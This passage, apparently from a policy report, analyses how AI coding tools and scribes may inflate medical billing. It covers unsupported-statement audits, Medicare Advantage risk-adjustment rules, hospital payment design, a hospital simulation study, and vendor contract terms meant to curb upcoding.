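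Their checks are meant to catch missing information as well as false additions. In their example, a woman comes to the emergency department with a blood clot in her lung after a long flight. The chart records her low oxygen, rapid heartbeat and use of oral contraceptives, but an AI summary includes only the diagnosis and the drug she received. The care is correct, but the next doctor may not see how sick she was or why the clot formed, and the hospital may not bill for the full severity.

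Under the proposal, physicians would set the limits on what each tool may do. Reviewers could trace every diagnosis to its source in the record. The hospital would log each change to the model, its instructions or its settings, keep the AI drafts and the clinicians' edits, and regularly check a sample of finished records. An outside auditor could also use these logs to see whether a diagnosis first appeared in a doctor's words or in the software's draft.

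The main measure is the unsupported-statement rate. A reviewer marks each factual statement in a sample as supported, unsupported or indeterminate, and the rate is

unsupported ÷ (supported + unsupported).

If a reviewer marks 170 statements as supported, 10 as unsupported and 20 as indeterminate, the unsupported rate is 10 ÷ 180, or 5.6 percent, leaving out the indeterminate statements. If those were all false, 15 percent of the 200 statements would be wrong. Smith and Judeh would report the indeterminate statements separately. Otherwise, a hospital could improve its score by calling doubtful statements indeterminate. If the rate passed a limit set in advance, the hospital would investigate, restrict the tool or pause it.

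Smith and Judeh suggest starting with one tool in one high-risk area. They would judge the trial mainly by whether staff send doctors more justified queries about the record, and later by whether corrections and denials fall. Neither measure is enough to detect drift toward revenue. Queries can add diagnoses that raise payment as easily as they remove false ones, so the hospital should count additions and removals separately. Denials could fall because the notes have become more persuasive. Checking a random sample of finished bills against laboratory results would be a better test.

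The proposal is untested, and Smith and Judeh do not claim it improves accuracy. It would require trained reviewers and could delay bills. They suggest that hospitals use automated checks for most records and expert review for the riskiest ones, and that smaller hospitals share staff. A hospital would also have more reason to look for missing diagnoses than for false ones, unless a payer or regulator could see the results.

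## Which payment rules and contracts weaken the incentive?

Payment rules can make an added diagnosis worth less, and contracts can keep a vendor from profiting when it adds one. Medicare has tested such rules most extensively in Medicare Advantage, where it lowers every plan's risk scores, limits which diagnoses count, and will soon ignore some that plans find by searching old charts:

| Rule | Payments for 2026 | Payments for 2027 |
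|---|---|---|
| Cut to every plan's risk scores | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Risk model | V28, fully in force for the first time | V28, with the same prices |
| Diagnoses from chart reviews not linked to a visit | Count | Do not count, except for members who switched insurers |
| Diagnoses from chart reviews linked to a visit | Count | Count |
| Diagnoses from home assessments | Count | Count |

### The same cut for every plan

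The 5.9 percent cut is the smallest the law allows. CMS could cut more but decided that the minimum was sufficient for 2027. MedPAC projected that a 4 percent excess would remain in 2026, which suggests that the minimum is too small.

A uniform cut can be right on average and wrong for every plan. Take two plans whose members would each cost $1,000 a month in traditional Medicare. Plan A's coding inflates its scores by 10 percent, Plan B codes accurately, and Medicare cuts both plans' scores by 5 percent:

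- Plan A: $1,000 × 1.10 × 0.95 = $1,045
- Plan B: $1,000 × 0.95 = $950

If the plans are the same size, Medicare pays an average of $997.50 per member, which is almost right. But Plan B has $95 less per member than its competitor to spend on care and benefits. It could get back to $1,000 by inflating its scores by 5.3 percent. The cut also does little to discourage plans from adding codes, because a diagnosis that would have brought in $200 still brings in $190.

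Several insurers and others who commented on the 2027 rules asked CMS to set larger cuts for plans that code more heavily. A cut of 9.1 percent for Plan A and none for Plan B would pay both correctly. But CMS would have to estimate each plan's coding intensity separately, and a plan with unusually sick members could look like a heavy coder.

Tiered cuts would also give plans a boundary to aim for. Suppose CMS cut payments by 9 percent for plans that inflate scores by more than 10 percent, and by 5 percent for the rest. For a member whose payment would be $1,000 without inflation or cuts, a plan at 9.9 percent would receive $1,044, and a plan at 10.1 percent would receive $1,002. Plans would probably keep their inflation just below the boundary, as German hospitals did with the birth weights they reported. CMS kept the uniform cut and said it would continue to monitor coding.

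CMS divides every score for 2027 by a normalization factor of 1.079, which follows the trend of scores in traditional Medicare. Those scores rose by about 2 percent from 2024 to 2025, compared with around 1 percent a year before the pandemic. CMS does not attribute the faster growth to AI. But if scribes lead doctors in traditional Medicare to record more illnesses, the factor will rise and every code in Medicare Advantage will pay less. An extra 1 percent on the factor would take about $2 a month off the $188 that a diabetes code adds. Plans whose doctors don't use scribes would also lose that money, even though they had gained nothing from the scribes.

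### The revised risk model

The V28 risk model pays for fewer diagnoses than the model it replaced. In *Medicare Advantage coding intensity during the first year of the V28 risk model implementation*, Johnson (2026), an analyst at MedPAC, calculated 2024 risk scores under both models. Johnson found that people in private plans had risk scores 18 percent higher than similar people in traditional Medicare under the old model, but only 9 percent higher under V28.

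The effect varied with how heavily an insurer had coded:

| Coding intensity under the old model | Change under V28, in percentage points | Share of members |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5% | −7.9 | 9.1% |
| 5 to 10% | −5.0 | 4.2% |
| 10 to 15% | −5.5 | 19.3% |
| 15 to 20% | −8.5 | 30.8% |
| 20 to 25% | −11.5 | 20.0% |
| Over 25% | −23.3 | 1.5% |

Under V28, the heaviest coders lost the most, which a uniform cut cannot achieve. But insurers that had coded almost like traditional Medicare lost more than those in the next two groups. An insurer that started 2.5 percent above traditional Medicare and lost 7.9 points would end up about 5 percent below it, or about 11 percent below after the uniform 5.9 percent cut. Healthcare Dive also reports that V28 penalized plans that weren't upcoding, typically small ones. Some of these plans may have healthier members, which MedPAC's method would count as lighter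 coding.

Medicare phased V28 in over three years, and in 2024 it determined only a third of each score. Even so, Johnson estimates that payments that year would have been $10 billion higher under the old model alone. There is little sign yet that members have suffered, since the rebates that plans use for extra benefits have stayed stable on average and enrollment has kept growing.

Plans can adapt by concentrating on the codes that still pay. Johnson examined the ten conditions that contributed most to the coding gap under the old model. V28 removed codes that accounted for 30 percent of the difference in how often the two programs recorded these conditions. The codes behind the other 70 percent remain, mainly for diabetes, heart failure, chronic lung disease and morbid obesity. Just 29 codes account for 52 percent of the original difference, and a vendor could easily tune its software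 to look for them.

MedPAC projects a gap of 10 percent for 2026, one percentage point higher than Johnson's estimate for 2024. The difference between the projection and the estimate is too small to show that plans have adapted.

CMS proposed to update the V28 payment model by replacing its 2018 diagnoses and 2019 spending with data from 2023 and 2024. If doctors have been finding milder cases of a condition, as Goodhart's law predicts, the newer data would lower the price of its code. Many commenters objected that the update would underpay plans for people with several chronic illnesses. CMS kept the old data for 2027, saying that plans needed more time to adjust to V28.

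According to CMS's fact sheet *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026), the agency had expected the new model and its normalization factor to lower payments by 3.32 percent. The final rules lower them by 1.12 percent, a difference worth roughly $12 billion a year. Part of the difference comes from a change in how CMS calculates the normalization factor.

Newer data would not solve the whole problem, because CMS sets the prices from the costs of patients in traditional Medicare. If only private plans look for mild cases, the average cost of a diabetic in traditional Medicare stays the same, and so does the price.

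### Diagnoses from chart reviews and home visits

Starting with 2027 payments, CMS will ignore most diagnoses from "unlinked" chart reviews, in which a plan reports a diagnosis from a patient's records without identifying the visit it came from. Plans submitted 88.8 million unlinked chart review records in 2023. CMS tried to match them to visits by patient, billing provider and date, but failed for about 85 percent.

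CMS expects the exclusion to reduce payments by 1.53 percent. Patil and Graham's *CMS Takes Aim at Upcoding* estimates that the same percentage reduction in the original proposal was worth more than $7 billion. The final rule makes an exception for members who had a different private insurer the year before, because their new plan may not be able to get the old visit records. Without that exception, the reduction would have been 1.78 percent.

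Most commenters opposed a complete exclusion. They said it would penalize plans, especially smaller and regional ones, for real diagnoses that technical problems kept them from linking. CMS answered that plans must already report every service they provide and can link a diagnosis to that report. The exception does not help a plan whose new member comes from traditional Medicare.

A plan could recover some of the lost revenue by finding the visits and linking the diagnoses to them. About 13 million of the 2023 records would be the easiest to link, because CMS's basic search already matched them to a visit. This would be legitimate if the visit supported the diagnosis. CMS says it adopted the rule to ensure that diagnoses come from face-to-face visits, not to lower coding intensity by a particular amount.

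Plans could also send more nurses to members' homes. A home assessment counts as a visit, so its diagnoses still raise payments even if nobody treats them. Some commenters asked CMS to exclude or restrict these diagnoses, and CMS said it would consider the idea for future models. Excluding them all would also end payment for real illnesses that a nurse was the first to notice. CMS could instead require a later visit for the same illness, but a plan might then arrange a brief follow-up just to satisfy the rule.

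The exclusion does not affect diagnoses from AI scribes, which record them during ordinary visits. It may even make scribes more attractive to plans, because a scribe's diagnoses are already linked to a visit.

Some commenters suggested using several years of diagnoses, so that a chronic illness would count even if nobody recorded it in the latest year. Suppose private plans record diabetes in 98 percent of their diabetic members each year, and doctors in traditional Medicare record it in 80 percent of their diabetic patients. If a diagnosis in either of the last two years counted, and omissions were independent from year to year, the shares would rise to nearly 100 and 96 percent, and the gap would shrink from 18 percentage points to 4. Plans would then gain less from pressing doctors to document old conditions every year, but a single false diagnosis would raise payments for two years.

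### Which diagnoses should raise a hospital's payment?

Medicare could reduce the reward for coding AI in hospitals by taking minor conditions off the CC list. Suppose 100 hip fracture stays are evenly split between a lower tier with a weight of 1.0 and a higher tier with a weight of 1.3. Of the 50 in the higher tier, 20 are there only because of D62, the anemia code, and their actual costs correspond to a weight of 1.1. If D62 stops counting as a CC, those 20 stays move down, and Medicare recalculates the weights from costs:

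- lower tier: (50 × 1.0 + 20 × 1.1) ÷ 70 ≈ 1.03
- higher tier: (50 × 1.3 − 20 × 1.1) ÷ 30 ≈ 1.43

Total spending does not change, but more of it goes to the stays that cost the most. At the current base rate, a hospital loses about $2,000 on each stay with D62 alone, which hurts hospitals whose anemic patients do need a lot of care. The shorter list also leaves hospitals and vendors fewer codes to pursue, but finding any other CC pays more because the gap between the tiers grows from about $2,217 to $2,990.

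Medicare made its list of complications and comorbidities (CCs) much stricter in the 2007 reform. Applied to existing claims, the new list would have reduced the share of patients with at least one CC from about 78 percent to about 40 percent. In 2019, CMS proposed changing the severity levels of nearly 1,500 diagnosis codes, mostly downward, but postponed the plan after hospitals objected.

CMS had expected hospitals to change their coding after 2007 and planned to cut base rates by 4.8 percent over three years to compensate. Congress reduced the first two cuts to 0.6 and 0.9 percent. CMS later estimated that changes in documentation and coding had raised payments by 5.4 percent by 2009. It lowered rates again in 2011 and 2012 to recover the excess, and Congress then ordered it to recover another $11 billion between 2014 and 2017.

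These cuts show that Medicare can take back money after a general rise in coding, but some hospitals paid for it up to a decade later. The cuts applied to every hospital so, like Plan B, a hospital that had not changed its coding lost money it had never gained. Hospitals also argued that CMS had mistaken sicker patients for better coding.

When CMS changed the DRGs, it could sort the same claims under both the old and new ones and see how much of the rise came from codes that mattered only under the new ones. CMS can't make a similar comparison for AI because hospitals have adopted coding AI gradually, under largely unchanged rules.

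The Peterson Health Technology Institute lists more targeted price cuts among the ideas from its January workshop. Payers could pay less for DRGs in which coding has intensified, or for visits billed at levels 4 and 5 by practices whose billing levels suddenly rise. Participants generally supported adjusting prices in some way.

A payment cut triggered by a sudden rise in coding would hit a practice that had just corrected years of under-coding, but not one that had always coded too high. This seems to matter, because hospitals with rapid growth in the anemia data started at about half the rate of the others. A practice could also avoid the cut by letting its new software raise codes slowly.

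The institute suggests that payers could eventually revalue visits and hospital stays to reflect how AI changes the time and effort they take. The price of a visit might fall if an AI scribe saves the doctor time, but it might also rise, since Medicare's prices include the cost of running a practice, which may include AI tools. Dai and colleagues point out that much depends on how the payment system classifies the cost of these tools.

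### Paying for test results or treatment

Medicare could let a diagnosis raise payment only if the patient met objective criteria. For acute blood loss anemia (D62), it might require a hemoglobin value below a fixed limit and have the hospital send that value with the claim. This would stop a hospital from coding anemia in a woman whose blood count barely changed, and it would end arguments between hospitals and insurers over whose definition applies.

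The hospital decides how often to test a patient's hemoglobin. Suppose the true level is just above the limit, and each test has a 10 percent chance of coming out below it. Running three independent tests instead of one raises the chance of qualifying from 10 percent to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. Medicare could require two low results in a row, but some patients with real anemia would then fail to qualify because staff saw no reason to test them again.

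Requiring treatment would be riskier for patients. If D62 raised payment only after a transfusion, a hospital would earn $2,217 more for transfusing a woman who needed only iron tablets, and the transfusion could cause a bad reaction.

Until October 2019, Medicare paid nursing homes more for patients who received more minutes of therapy, and the highest payment category began at 720 minutes a week. Many patients received just over 720 minutes, which is hard to explain by medical need. Medicare then based payment on patients' diagnoses and other characteristics, and the amount of therapy fell quickly. The new system removed the reward for extra therapy but made diagnoses more valuable, a problem that treatment requirements are meant to solve.

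### Paying for outcomes

Paying hospitals for better patient health can still reward false diagnoses, even though they don't make anyone healthier. Some hospitals treat sicker patients than others, so a fair comparison has to adjust for illness, and Medicare usually does that with the same diagnosis codes used for billing.

Its hospital readmissions program shows the difficulty. Since October 2012, Medicare has cut payments to hospitals where too many patients return within 30 days after treatment for conditions such as heart failure and pneumonia. The cut can reach 3 percent of a hospital's base payments. Medicare uses each patient's age and recorded diagnoses to estimate how many should have returned, then in effect calculates

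actual readmissions ÷ expected readmissions.

Suppose 210 of a hospital's 1,000 heart failure patients return to the hospital and Medicare expected 200. The ratio of actual to expected returns is 1.05, which suggests a problem. The hospital then buys coding AI that makes its patients appear sicker, so the expected number rises to 215. The ratio falls to 0.98, although the same 210 patients came back.

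Something similar probably happened across the country. In early 2011, a new standard for electronic claims let hospitals list many more diagnoses. Ody, Msall, Dafny and two colleagues found in 2019 that this change explained about half of the apparent fall in readmissions that others had credited to the program. Most of the added diagnoses may have been accurate, but the longer lists still made it look as if hospitals had prevented more readmissions than they had.

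Medicare recalculates expected readmissions from all hospitals' data, so if every hospital codes more diagnoses, the effect largely cancels out. A hospital without coding AI would then look worse because its competitors' patients appeared sicker. Hospitals can also avoid a readmission by keeping a returning patient under observation, which the measure does not count. Hospitals that treat many poor patients may have high readmission rates for reasons beyond their control, so Medicare now compares hospitals with others that serve similar shares of low-income patients.

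Medicare could rely less on codes by adjusting for laboratory results and vital signs at admission. Hospitals would find those harder to change than a diagnosis list, but they would have to collect and report more data.

Medicare Advantage also pays plans quality bonuses based on star ratings. In November 2026, CMS proposed changes that would cut these bonuses by more than $100 billion over a decade, according to *CMS proposes $100B cut to Medicare Advantage star ratings pay* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026). Insurers will almost certainly challenge the changes in court if CMS adopts them.

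### Searching for better rules in a simulation

A rule that stops one kind of gaming may encourage another. Wang and colleagues studied this in May 2026 with Medi-Sim, a simulated hospital in which an administrator sets the rules and teams of clinicians respond. The teams can change how they code, which patients they accept, how long patients wait, how much effort they make, and how they assign scarce resources. In simplified form, each team tries to increase

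α × (revenue − cost) + β × patients' health + bonus − fatigue,

where α and β are the weights on money and health. The researchers tried 121 combinations of α and β, with 30 simulated runs for each.

When profit mattered most, the teams upcoded and turned away complex patients more often than simple ones. When profit and health had equal weight, both problems lessened, but the teams delayed complex patients instead. Their measured performance also rose as patients' true health fell, with a correlation of −0.66. A larger bonus for measured performance made this mismatch worse.

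Stricter coding audits reduced upcoding but more than doubled the teams' preference for simple patients. The same shift would be costly in Medicare Advantage, where favorable selection already raises payments more than coding does. MedPAC (2026) estimates that favorable selection will raise payments by about 11 percent in 2026.

Wang and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the rules repeatedly and keep the versions that scored best. When the goal was profit alone, the upcoding rate rose from 0.76 to 0.81. When the goal combined the hospital's funds and reputation, with penalties for unsafe or dishonest behavior, the results were much better:

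| Rules | Upcoding rate | Patients rejected | Hospital's funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-seeking baseline | 0.758 | 6.8% | 7,288 |
| Best rules the search started from | 0 | 5.8% | 5,446 |
| Rules after the search | 0 | 3.3% | 5,481 |

The search found rules that eliminated upcoding and kept about three-quarters of the baseline's funds. The best starting rules had already eliminated upcoding, so the search mainly reduced rejections. When it started only from neutral rules, it did not find a comparable solution.

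The language model could also edit parts of the formulas that decide how teams code and treat patients. A real payer can change what it pays doctors but cannot rewrite how they respond. The search kept the audit rules fixed, so it could not find a better audit policy. Wang and colleagues used invented patients, did not calibrate the simulator to real hospitals, and say it cannot show what would work in practice. The simulator is most useful as a warning to check who gets treated, and how soon, whenever a payer makes upcoding harder.

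### What a hospital can put in a vendor's contract

A hospital can change its vendor's incentives without waiting for Medicare to change its payment rules. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of hospitals with and without the contract terms described here, so the argument for them is based on reasoning and on what happened in related cases.

The simplest contract term for weakening the incentive is a fixed fee that does not depend on revenue. If a vendor receives 15 percent of the revenue its coding tool adds, it earns about $333 from a D62 anemia code worth $2,217, whether or not the patient had anemia. Under a fixed fee, it earns nothing directly from the code. AI scribes are commonly sold at a fixed price already. A fixed fee is harder on small clinics, which must pay even if the tool doesn't help them. It can also pressure a clinic to bill more to recover the cost, and the vendor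 still has a reason to raise revenue if the clinic will consider revenue when deciding whether to renew.

Dai and colleagues therefore advise clinicians to judge vendors on clinical and operational results instead of visit levels or HCC diagnoses. For a scribe, these could include doctors' after-hours work and the share of statements in its notes that match the recording. Time saved is a poor measure by itself, because a scribe can save time by writing plausible notes that doctors barely check. The vendor would put its effort into whichever results the contract measured, as the model of workers with several duties predicts.

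A clawback makes the vendor return money if a payer later takes back what a code earned. Returning the fee alone would be too weak. If auditors catch 10 percent of false codes, the vendor still expects to keep about $299 of its $333. To remove the profit, the vendor would have to owe

$333 ÷ 0.10 = $3,330

for each false code that auditors catch. A small vendor might go bankrupt before it could pay such sums.

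Dai and colleagues suggest clawbacks that apply when payers offset a hospital's gains. These protect the hospital's budget, but they could punish a vendor for correct codes when an insurer downcodes claims without reading the records. They would also reward the vendor for favoring codes that payers rarely question. Tying clawbacks to the hospital's own random chart reviews would avoid both problems, as long as the vendor did not know which charts the hospital would check.

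The contract can also require settings that add a code only after a person accepts it, since Dai and colleagues advise against automatic acceptance. If a doctor sees 20 patients a day and spends 10 seconds on each of four proposed codes per patient, the review takes about 13 minutes, or about half of the 27 minutes that scribes saved primary care clinicians in an eight-hour day.

Doctors can also click to accept a code without checking it, much as Cigna's doctors signed refusals without opening patients' files. The screen could show the sentence or test result behind each code and leave the code off the bill unless the doctor selects it. To test whether doctors are checking, the hospital could occasionally insert a false suggestion and count how many doctors accept it, as long as it removes the code before billing.

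Finally, a hospital can separate the people who tune the tool from those responsible for billing revenue. A clinical team would approve changes to the tool's instructions and to the threshold at which it proposes a code, without seeing how much each change would earn. This separation is meant to prevent the kind of influence seen at Practice Fusion, where the opioid maker's marketing staff helped design the alert. Billing staff see rejected claims first, so they would still need a way to report errors, but the clinical team would decide whether to change the tool.

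The separation would be weak if both teams answered to an executive whose bonus depended on revenue. A small practice may have only one person for both jobs, so it would have to rely on the vendor's own separation of the two. The vendor could undo the separation by tuning the tool centrally for all clients, so the contract should require it to disclose such changes and let the hospital test them before they take effect.
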